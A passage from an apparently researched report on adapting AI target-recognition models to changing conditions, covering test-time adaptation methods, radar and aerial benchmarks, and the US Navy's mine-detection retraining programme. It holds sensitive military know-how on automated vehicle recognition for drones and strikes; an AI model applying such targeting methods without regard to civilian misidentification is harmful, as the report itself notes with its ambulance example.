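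This helps with a dusty tank in a column but endangers an ambulance behind it. If the model is 80% sure that the ambulance isn't a tank, the same calculation raises the probability that it is one from 20% to 69%. The arithmetic is correct if nine in ten vehicles after a tank are also tanks, but the likely victim of an error is a civilian driving near armour. A unit should also keep the uncorrected score, particularly where a detection may lead to a strike.

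The correction also needs a reasonably accurate model to start from. Kim and colleagues tested it on 15 kinds of image damage and found that it helped only when the unadapted model was more than about 48% accurate. Below that, the method learned its sequences from too many wrong predictions and lowered accuracy. The threshold comes from one set of ten-class photographs and would differ elsewhere.

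### Controlling the share of each prediction

Collapse is a growing imbalance in the predictions, so some methods act on that imbalance directly. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's certainty loss H(x) by the share of recent predictions that fall in the same class:

loss = average of H(x) / (K · share of x's predicted class)

K is the number of classes. At hospital 5, where the model classified 85% of samples as normal, each "normal" prediction would have a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each "tumour" prediction a weight of 3.33. The rarer predictions would then have as much total influence as the common ones.

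Average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% for the unadapted network, 87.9% for Tent and 96.5% for the reweighted version. Despite its average, Tent fell to about 50% on many pairs, no better than guessing, while the reweighted version had no such failures.

In these hospital data the true classes were balanced, so pushing the predictions towards balance was correct. When the stream is unbalanced, the method can treat correct predictions as errors. On ImageNet-C sorted by class, a vision transformer scored 39.8% without adaptation and 53.0% with Tent. Reweighting gave 42.2% when the software estimated the class shares from roughly the last ten batches, and 56.2% when it used roughly the last hundred, which was long enough to include several classes.

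Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, sets the shares more strictly. It keeps a queue of recent predictions, usually 1,024, and rescales them until each class has a chosen total. The model then learns from the rescaled predictions. Suppose the queue holds predictions for four vehicles, with tank probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The probabilities total 3 for tanks and 1 for trucks, and the target is 2 each. The software multiplies every tank probability by 2/3 and every truck probability by 2, then rescales each vehicle's two values to add up to 1. The tank probabilities become 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, which total 2.09, and further rounds bring the total closer to 2.

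The model now learns that two of the four are probably trucks, which is false if all four are tanks. Amar and Lindenbaum still found that equal targets helped on very unequal streams when the model was close to collapse without them. The table gives the average error on their stream in which 50 classes contain 84% of the images. The speed is how strongly each batch changes the model.

| Speed of adaptation | No control of shares | Equal shares | True shares |
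|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

The uncontrolled model collapsed in two of three runs at the fast setting but was stable at the slow one, where forcing equal shares made it slightly worse. Speed therefore mattered about as much as the repair, and a unit without labels has little except the warning signs of collapse to help it choose a speed.

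Equal targets do more harm when some classes are missing. With only 50 of the 1,000 classes present, cautious EATA reduced its error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes through the images. It reached only 48.7% with equal targets, because the software kept assigning predictions to missing classes, and 42.6% with the true shares. The estimates used in prior correction could supply these shares, but snow that makes lorries look like tanks distorts those estimates too.

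### When the right action is to do almost nothing

If only the class proportions have changed, the model's features are still correct and adaptation has nothing to repair. This case is worth testing separately, because a method that seems to work well in fog may make the model worse in clear weather, when only the proportions change.

Jang and Chung came close to such a test with CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that researchers collected to resemble the original test images as closely as possible. With the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest, the unadapted model was 88.3% accurate. Replacing the model's averages reduced accuracy to 64.6%, and so did Tent. DART reached 85.6%, still below the unadapted model. Combining DART with ODS, a method that weights classes by their estimated frequency, gave 88.5%, which is within the margin of error of the unadapted model's accuracy.

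Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, present a method that shifts features without changing the model's parameters. It separates the directions in the embedding that strongly affect the final answer from those that hardly do, and uses the weak directions to estimate how far new conditions have displaced the strong ones. Where the inputs had not shifted, its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unadapted model's, which is very desirable.

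For the order-based method, the equivalent test is a stream in random order. Kim and colleagues built in an optional check as a fallback for this case, which compares the learned sequence with plain class frequencies. Random order lowered accuracy by an average of 0.15 points with the check and 3.9 points without it. But when consecutive images nearly always shared a class, the check reduced the method's benefit from 12.2 points to 6.4. A force that doesn't know what traffic to expect should probably still use the check.

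Resetting the model limits the damage from any method that changes it, but also discards whatever the model has learned. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Tent returned to the source model after every 100 images. On undamaged photographs, its accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the unadapted model's, even when nearly every image had the same class as the one before. But a reset doesn't repair the averages of an unbalanced batch, so that error returns with the next batch of tanks.

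### How fast can a model recover?

An armed force also needs to know how long a model will perform badly after conditions change. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines recovery time as the number of batches until the model's excess loss stays below a target ε with high probability. Excess loss is the model's loss minus that of the best model that unlabelled training could produce while staying close to the source model.

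Three quantities largely determine this time. B is the batch size. α is the alignment between gains in certainty and gains in accuracy. C measures how much the images depend on one another, and it equals 1 when they are independent. When the unlabelled objective has no systematic bias, recovery takes at least on the order of

C / (B · α² · ε)

batches for any method that learns from noisy gradients of that objective. The paper also proves that simple adaptation, with one update per batch, needs no more than about this many, apart from a logarithmic factor. A cleverer update rule therefore can't gain much under these assumptions. Better recovery requires a better training signal, more independent images or some labels.

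Alignment matters most because recovery time depends on its square, so halving the alignment roughly quadruples the number of steps. In a simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 19 steps with an alignment of 0.2, 77 with 0.1 and 322 with 0.05. The size of the original shift has only a logarithmic effect. Alignment is probably worse after a move from desert to jungle than after a change of light, but if it were equally good, recovery needn't take much longer.

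Correlated images reduce the effective batch size to B/C. The theory describes the correlation by a number ϱ between 0 and 1, which sets how quickly dependence fades from one step to the next, and gives

C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

When ϱ is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 64 images is equivalent to about 13 independent ones. When ϱ is 0.81, C is 37, and the same batch is equivalent to fewer than two. These are cautious bounds, but they explain why a model may learn very little from an hour of video of one convoy.

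If the proxy objective is too biased for the target accuracy, the guarantee fails and waiting longer doesn't restore it. The paper shows this with Tent on ImageNet-C, using a Dirichlet distribution to make the order of classes increasingly uneven.

| Concentration | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy | Kinds of damage on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 of 15 |
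| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 of 15 |

In the last row, the average update that made the model more certain also made it less accurate. More data of the same kind would only reduce its accuracy further.

The theory also bounds the share of time that a model spends above its error target. If a stream of T batches contains S shifts, each recovery takes τ batches, and the chance of missing the target after recovery is δ, then

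share of time above target ≤ δ + (S + 1) · τ / T

With 1,000 batches, nine shifts, a recovery time of 20 batches and a δ of 5%, the bound is 25%. If the alignment halves, recovery takes four times as long and the bound rises to 85%, which guarantees very little. If conditions on a front line change faster than a model recovers, it may never be properly adapted to them.

These results assume that the model stays near its starting point and that its loss has a convenient mathematical shape there. Nobody can verify these assumptions in the field. "Recovered" means close to the best that unlabelled training can achieve, which may still be bad. The theory is more useful to testers with labelled footage, who can measure alignment and recovery time for the streams they expect.

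### Do these streams resemble a convoy, a patrol or a front line?

None of these studies used military footage. Footage of a convoy is most like a class-sorted stream, since many similar vehicles pass in a row. But a drone films the same tank in dozens of consecutive frames, while a benchmark stream shows a different photograph each time. Alhuwaider and colleagues tested short video clips of tracked objects, which do repeat in this way. On these clips, RoTTA, an adaptation method designed for skewed streams, was 5.1% accurate without a memory, 34.2% with the memory that rejects near-duplicates, and 0.6% with one class-balanced memory. The comparison leaves out the unadapted model, so it doesn't show whether any of this adaptation improved accuracy.

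Class-sorted streams can also make a method look better than it is. In Nielen and colleagues' class-sorted test, a rival method called ROID scored 86.4% with a vision transformer, against 39.8% for the unadapted model. ROID estimates the class proportions of each batch, which helps greatly when almost the whole batch belongs to one class. With a different network in the same test, it scored 2.7%. Neither score is strong evidence of how ROID would perform on a mixed group, such as a convoy that includes two buses and an ambulance.

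The scene on a patrol changes gradually, and what the patrol sees next depends on what it has just seen. The closest evidence for this case is the small gain that Kim and colleagues' method made on wildlife cameras and body sensors. Problems may also arise if a headquarters server processes video from several patrols in one batch, because a single average suits neither the fog in one valley nor the sunshine in another. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, found that existing methods lost 15.5% of accuracy on average when batches mixed several kinds of damage. Their remedy groups images with similar features at each layer and normalises each group separately. If the server records which drone sent each image, keeping the feeds apart would be simpler.

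Conditions at the front line match the benchmarks least well. Class imbalance there can last for months, some training classes never appear, and new ones do. Benchmarks usually vary image damage and class proportions independently, but in war the two have common causes. Frozen ground lets armour move, so snow and tanks may arrive in the same week, and a rise in "tank" predictions could then come from more tanks, from misclassified images, or from both. Amar and Lindenbaum's persistent stream does test long-lasting imbalance. With the same 50 classes dominant through more than 400,000 images, EATA's error grew from 58.1% in the first pass to 78.6% in the fifth. Adding SCALAR with equal targets kept the error near 49%, a difference that a trial ending after the first pass would mostly have missed.

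The settings of these benchmarks don't transfer easily. A Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 had little effect on Tent on ImageNet-C, but with the same value Tent was only 14.8% accurate on CIFAR-10-C. The second test had ten classes instead of 1,000 and let errors build up across changing conditions, and either difference could explain the result. A supplier's report that a method is "robust at 0.1" is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a detector with a dozen vehicle types. A better test would replay labelled drone video in its original order and compare the adapted model with an unadapted copy.

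## What do tests on aerial, radar and sonar data show?

Aerial and radar images are closer to military use than photographs of animals and house numbers. Most public tests on aerial and radar data measure how much accuracy a model loses in new conditions, and very few also try to adapt the model.

### One simulated city in different weather

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) presents MDS-A, a set of aerial images for studying changes in weather. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. The researchers placed a virtual drone at random points above a city in the AirSim simulator and took downward-facing pictures. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One has clear weather, and each of the other five has one heavy effect (dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow) and low levels of the rest. Three test sets mix several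 kinds of heavy weather.

They trained one detector on each training set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Training weather | Same weather | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
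| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The detector trained in clear weather did much worse than the others on every mixed set. The kind of bad weather in training mattered surprisingly little, and training on falling leaves helped as much as training on snow. This may be because each bad-weather set also contained a little of the other effects, while the clear set contained none. The results don't show how well a detector trained in snow works in fog alone, although the dataset includes the held-out images needed to test this.

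Ngu and colleagues also tried error-detection rules. Software learns from the training data which conditions tend to accompany mistakes, such as a pedestrian's box overlapping a vehicle's, and discards detections that meet those conditions. On test set 2, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell from 0.14 to 0.13. For every 1,000 real objects, that means about 110 false alarms instead of 735, and ten fewer correct detections. The detector still missed 87% of the objects, because the rules only remove detections and can't add the missing ones. The rules changed nothing for the leaf, rain and fog detectors. For the snow and dust detectors, they raised precision by two or three percentage points and lowered recall by one to five.

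In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined six detectors, each trained in different weather, and tested them on 15 mixed sets. They estimate how likely each detection is to be wrong from how far its embedding lies from typical training examples. Their software then accepts as many labels as it can while limiting how often an object gets two different labels. Without an attacker, its F1 was within 0.005 of the best form of majority voting, so it offered little advantage over voting when only the weather changed. Before scoring, the researchers removed every detection that matched no real object, which a unit without labels can't do. The scores therefore leave out false alarms on empty ground.

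The same study used real drone images from a colour camera and an infrared camera. Vans and freight cars were too rare for the model to learn, so the test covered only cars, trucks and buses. Researchers often drop rare classes, but the test then leaves out the problem an armed force most needs to solve, which is learning to recognise them.

### Why a radar image changes so much

Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. Flat metal plates and corners send strong echoes back only in certain directions, so a bright spot on a tank can disappear when the tank turns.

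The depression angle, which measures how steeply the radar looks down, also changes the picture. On flat ground, a vehicle's radar shadow has the length

shadow = height / tan(depression angle)

A vehicle three metres high casts a shadow of about 11 metres at 15°, three metres at 45° and 1.7 metres at 60°. Tall objects also cause a distortion called layover. The top of a tree can be closer to the antenna than its base, so the top appears shifted towards the radar in the image, where it may cover a parked vehicle.

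The background also affects the vehicle's own echoes, because pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Wet or rough ground reflects them differently from tarmac. The radar's frequency and polarisation (the direction in which its waves oscillate), the turret's position and any external fuel tanks also influence which parts of the vehicle look bright.

### MSTAR and the grass around the tanks

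According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of studies on radar target recognition still use MSTAR, a US military dataset from the 1990s. Its standard test covers ten types of vehicle, with training images at a depression angle of 17° and test images at 15°. Recent networks score about 99% on this test. The extended tests use steeper angles, different versions of a vehicle or added noise. But according to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the test that goes up to 45° includes only three types of target.

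Part of the 99% comes from the ground around the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central part of every MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the ground alone is often enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. As evidence that such networks do, Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which removing the ground from the test images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Some of that drop probably occurred because images with the ground blanked out look unlike the training images. In another experiment Shaya cites, replacing the ground with different ground reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

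A network trained only on simulated images cannot learn this shortcut. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) tested such networks in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a study funded by the French defence ministry. They took one three-dimensional model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, and their simulator produced 21,600 radar images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. They varied the background and noise at random during training, then tested the networks on the real MSTAR images.

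| Simulated ground | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat | 79.4% |
| One kind of rough ground | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| Nine kinds mixed, five networks averaged | 87% |

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, scored almost 88% by mixing images from two simulators. These scores are arguably better evidence that a network can recognise vehicles than the usual 99%. They are also far better than the Dutch detector's result after training only on simulated photographs, but MSTAR is an easier test because each image has one centred vehicle and nearly all the public images come from one place.

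Even so, the method may be fragile. Other researchers had scored almost 95% on SAMPLE, a dataset whose makers closely matched the simulated vehicles to the real ones. Camus and colleagues report that the score fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable setup, and they consider such a close match unlikely in real operations.

### Larger radar tests in 2025 and 2026

The ATRNet-STAR dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, imaged at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. Liu, Li and colleagues tested ten networks on it. The table includes two of them: ConvNeXt, first trained on photographs, and SARATR-X, first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

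| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| One polarisation to others | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° to steeper angles | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Viewing directions of 0–60° to all others | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

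A force may lose little accuracy when it changes its radar's frequency, but most of it when it moves from open ground into a town. The last column also makes the results look better than a buyer should expect, because four different networks lead in different rows and a buyer has to choose one beforehand. The first row is probably too high, because a random split can put nearly identical images of the same vehicle in both the training and the test set. Some of the apparent loss in the other rows may therefore come from an inflated starting point.

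Shaya repeated the change of scene with parts of each image blanked out.

| What the network received | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background without the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background recovered eight points of a 74-point loss. The rest of the loss could come from changes in the vehicle's own echoes or from the ground that remained. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground.

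Training on more radar images didn't solve the problem. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt on the standard tests, which suggests that it had learned more about terrain. In Shaya's test, it scored 16.8% on whole images from new scenes. The higher-scoring network differs between Shaya's test and the original benchmark, so neither is clearly better in new scenes.

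Shaya also measured how accuracy changed with the gap in depression angle between training and test images, using 230 training images per vehicle type in every trial. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. For a test at 45°, training only on images taken at 30° gave 71.0% accuracy, and replacing half of them with images taken at 15° gave 63.9%. If a force can make only a few collection flights, it should probably fly them near the angle it expects to use.

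### When the library has gaps

One of Shaya's experiments comes closer than any other public radar test to combining a change of conditions with unequal groups. Armed forces' reference libraries of radar images may cover most vehicles at a given angle but lack a few. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only the first angle, then tested the networks on all 40 types at the second angle. Shaya rotated the ten missing types so that each of the 40 was left out in turn.

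| Training angle → test angle | All 40 types missing at the test angle | Ten types missing: accuracy on those ten | Ten types missing: accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding library images of the other 30 vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the ten for which it had no training images at 60°. It seems to have learned that any image taken at 60° shows one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten missing types to those 30, whereas random guessing among all 40 would have assigned 75%.

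Overall accuracy can hide this failure until the mix of vehicles changes. If the ten missing types make up a quarter of the vehicles at 60°, overall accuracy is about 54%. If they make up three-quarters, it drops to 24%. A new enemy vehicle could cause such a subpopulation shift if it appeared first in small numbers and then in columns.

Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest library entry for every candidate type, and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The aircraft already records the angle, so the check adds almost no work. Checking only the type the network predicts isn't enough, because the network usually misclassifies a missing launcher as a vehicle the library covers well. But checking all 40 types would send every image at 60° to an analyst, so someone has to decide which missing vehicles are plausible in that sector. Shaya didn't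 test how well this would work.

### Has anyone tried adaptation on these data?

No public study appears to apply test-time adaptation or label-shift correction to recognising vehicles in radar images. The closest label-shift experiments, described earlier, used satellite images of land cover, and researchers have tried test-time adaptation on similar images. These methods have also received little attention for detecting objects from the air. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, describes test-time adaptation as established in classification "but barely explored in detection".

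Work on related tasks has begun. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (2026) covers tracking objects from drones, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) covers estimating whether a radar detector still works. Other researchers adapt radar detectors before use, with a set of unlabelled images from the new sensor. According to *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025), such methods choose pseudo-labels using what they learned from the old data, so they stay biased towards it.

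The radar results give some reason to doubt that the methods tested on photographs would transfer to radar. Certainty training tends to fail when a model starts out mostly wrong, and after a change of scene, even the best radar network in the benchmark is wrong two times out of three. After a change of frequency band, the model is still right nearly nine times in ten, so certainty training would be much safer to use but would have less room to improve the results.

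Correcting for class proportions looks more promising, because the aircraft records the angle and the software could use the hit and false-alarm rates measured at that angle. But if the library has no data on a vehicle at that angle, there would be no such rates for it.

### Sonar and the seabed

Sonar builds images from sound, and the seabed affects them much as the ground affects radar images. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for proposals from small companies, describes recognition software built for uniform seabeds with little marine life. The software has trouble separating targets from clutter in coastal waters because the seabed varies, objects lie on the bottom and marine life is abundant.

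The Navy wanted fewer false alarms, and would consider an improvement significant if performance in these waters approached the existing requirement for simple waters. This implies that performance was well below that requirement, but the call gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The Navy also asked for software that learns from operators' decisions, an idea it has pursued in its retraining programme.

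### Combinations without a public test

No public radar test appears to change both the class proportions and the scene or angle. ATRNet-STAR has roughly equal numbers of each vehicle type by design, and Shaya's gaps affect the training set while the test set stays balanced. MDS-A varies the weather over one simulated city, so its class mix should stay much the same. These datasets also consist of separate images, so they can't be used to test a model on an hour of video of one convoy. Amar and Lindenbaum leave testing SCALAR on naturally occurring streams and on detection to future work.

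Researchers could fill part of this gap with data they already have, for example by drawing mostly trucks from ATRNet-STAR's city images and mostly cars from the rest. Other combinations require new data. ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are civilian and stood apart from one another, and most flights took place on dry nights. Researchers therefore can't use the dataset to test how models handle tanks in snow, wrecks beside working vehicles, or armour under nets, the conditions in which Project Maven's models and Ukrainian drones reportedly struggled.

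Armed forces may have run such tests in private. The Navy promised its bidders sonar and video data, but only the Pentagon and its contractors may receive it, and the Navy warned that later work might become classified. The owners of MSTAR never released all its images, or the details of how they were collected that might explain why a vehicle can be identified from the grass around it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether military models cope better with changing conditions than public ones. Military models might, because their developers have more pictures of the vehicles they need to recognize.

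But tests on restricted data aren't necessarily harder. When a bidder asked whether the Navy's sensors would change, the Navy said they probably would, but that it had "no expectation for the algorithm to perform against datasets it was not trained on".

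## How do armed forces retrain models in the field?

If a supplier doesn't expect its software to work on unfamiliar data, someone has to retrain it whenever the data change. The best-documented attempt to do this quickly is Project AMMO, the US Navy's programme for updating the models that help uncrewed underwater vehicles find mines.

### False alarms in new waters

When the US Navy moved some of its mine-hunting vehicles to a new location, their vision software began to raise false alarms, according to *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025). Beck and Plumb headed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office at the time. Alex Campbell, who leads DIU's work with the Navy, gave the reason in a case study by Latent AI, one of the programme's suppliers: the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

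That is covariate shift, but a change in proportions can also cause more false alarms. Like the vehicle detector in the first section, a model that is no worse at judging any single object will still raise more false alarms in a bay with more clutter. The Navy has not said publicly how much of the increase came from the look of the seabed and how much from the amount of clutter on it.

To fix the models on the Lionfish, a small underwater vehicle, crews removed the software and mailed it to engineers, who returned it about six months later, according to Beck's remarks in Taylor (2024), *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*. Beck and Plumb add that people had to fly hard drives around because the Pentagon's secure networks are separate. Recognition updates also had to wait for hardware maintenance, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post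 by Domino Data Lab, the programme's main software supplier. Training a recognition model of this size usually takes hours or days, so most of the six months probably went on transport, waiting and permissions.

### The new cycle, step by step

DIU received 30 proposals for a faster process and signed agreements with five companies in the autumn of 2022. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* names Domino's four partners as Latent AI, Fiddler AI, Weights & Biases and Arize AI. These companies supply tools, while other contractors develop the models.

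The cycle begins when a vehicle returns with sonar and camera recordings. Somebody then has to select the useful ones, because most show empty seabed. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes a tool that helps by plotting the images' embeddings on a flat map, with similar images close together. A cluster of field images far from any training images suggests a type of seabed or object that the model hasn't learned, so developers know where to look first. But distances on the map are only approximate, and a mine that the network represents as a rock will still appear among the rocks.

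People then label the selected images. This may be the hardest step for underwater systems, because a blurred sonar shape could be a mine or an oil drum, and telling which may require a diver or a second vehicle with a camera. In their accounts, the suppliers focus on software and don't report the number of labels or the hours spent labelling.

Developers then retrain the model in a shared workspace that Domino provides on a government cloud. Three contractor teams can work there at once without seeing one another's restricted data. The new version should have to pass a regression test, which runs it on old test images to check that it still gets them right. Beck and Plumb expect suppliers to deliver an evaluation dataset for such tests with every model.

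After that, engineers compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision. Latent AI supplies the software for this step. Compression changes some of the model's answers, so the compressed version needs its own test on the same kind of chip the vehicle carries. Latent AI says its software can then send the update over the air. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so in practice the vehicle has to surface or return to its ship first.

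In the last step, monitoring, Fiddler's software compares new images with the training data and sends an alert when they differ. According to the Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), the combined system also lets the Navy track how well different models perform in the field and identify their failures. Measuring true performance requires objects whose identity a diver or camera has confirmed. Images of these objects can also be used to train the next model, but developers must keep some out of training, or the next test will overstate the new model's performance.

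### What the Navy measured and what suppliers promise

At an exercise in the autumn of 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and gave them to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* claims a larger drop in retraining time, from 12 months to six days. Commodore Shaun Lieb, quoted by Verdict, said the project had improved the Navy's ability to detect targets.

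| Reported improvement | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to a few days per update | Beck and Plumb; Defense Daily | Exercise |
| Six months to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australia | Taylor, quoting Beck | Official's remarks |
| Deployment from six months to six days, retraining from 12 months to six days | Domino Data Lab | Supplier's case study |
| Ready for a new sea in a week instead of a year | Stone, quoting a Domino executive | Hypothetical move from the Baltic to the Strait of Hormuz |
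| Better detection | Verdict, quoting Lieb | Commander's statement, without a figure |

The fall from six months to about a week is fairly well supported, since officials and suppliers agree on it, but the 12-month figure comes only from Domino. Retraining is also easier in an exercise than in a war, because organisers can have engineers, labellers and the people who grant permission ready.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Suppose a model finds 60% of mines after a move, retraining raises this to 85%, and conditions change every 90 days. With a six-day retraining cycle, the model averages 83% over the 90 days. With a six-month cycle, every update arrives after conditions have changed again. But if retraining raises the share of mines found only to 62%, the six-day cycle averages 62%, and the Navy still has a poor model despite the fast updates.

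A fall in false alarms wouldn't by itself show that retraining had improved the mine-detection model, because developers can also reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, which makes the model miss more mines. A convincing test would compare the hit rates and false-alarm rates of the old and new models on the same stretch of seabed. The Navy may have run such a test, but it hasn't published one.

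The Navy's incentives now favour speed. Domino reports that the Navy's July 2026 data and AI strategy introduces a measure called Mean Time to Effect, the time taken to turn raw data into an operational result. A programme could reduce that time by shortening its tests.

### The contracts and the Strait of Hormuz

In 2025 the Navy gave Domino a one-year, $16.5 million contract for software licences and integration. The Navy awarded it without competition, under a rule for cases where only one supplier can meet the need, according to the contract notice reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DoD WHS inks $17M Software Licenses and Integration Services contract*. Axios reported that the work would extend beyond mines.

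A second contract, worth up to $99.7 million, followed in April 2026. The United States and Iran had fought a war that spring, and the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Stone linked the contract to that operation and reported that the software could train underwater drones within days to identify new types of mine. The Navy had no immediate comment.

It is unclear whether the software helped. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) credits divers and underwater drones with the clearance, but drones can search with older models or record sonar images for people to examine later. The Navy has since ordered more Lionfish vehicles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. The order suggests that the Navy is satisfied with the vehicles, but it doesn't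 show whether the retrained models helped.

### Small models and large archives in Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. Developers can retrain these models quickly and run them on cheap chips. The data come from a company's own battlefield operations or from social media. Military authorities can also select a relevant part of the defence ministry's larger collection and let a company train on it inside a protected military environment.

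A small model of this kind doesn't need to work everywhere if a company retrains it often for one kind of drone and one kind of target. But it may fail sooner when the unit moves, so the unit can use it only if the company keeps retraining it. Many companies also sell recognition software on a separate module that fits several types of drone. One update can then serve all of them, although switching drones can itself cause a covariate shift, because the new drone may fly higher or hold its camera at a different angle.

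CSIS reports that the distance at which drones recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. This is real progress, but it doesn't show that recognition became more accurate. CSIS also says the software counters camouflage that deceives the human eye, which is hard to reconcile with Ihor Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The software may do well against some nets and decoys and badly against others. The scale was also modest at first, as Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

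Archives of battlefield data have grown. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million labelled frames, mainly from the army's battle-management system, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). In September 2026 Ukraine opened the platform to Britain, which invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, as Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Russia has a similar platform with more than 40 participating organisations, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (Sputnik, 2026), a state-media report.

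Footage is far more plentiful than labels. At 30 frames a second, five million frames would be only 46 hours of continuous video. If each vehicle appears in 100 frames, the collection contains about 50,000 vehicle sightings, many of them probably on similar ground. It is still very valuable for recognising Russian armour in Ukrainian fields. A British force in the Arctic or the Gulf would also have to collect its own images, much as Maven's suppliers needed new pictures for Ukraine.

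### Sharing updates instead of images

In federated training, units keep their images and share only changes to the model. A central server sends every unit the same model. Each unit trains its copy on its own labelled images and sends back the new parameters. The server averages them and starts another round:

θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

Here θ_k are the parameters from unit k, n_k is the number of images that unit has, and n is the total number of images across all units. The raw images never leave the unit. The parameters can still reveal something about them, so a security officer may want to restrict the parameters too.

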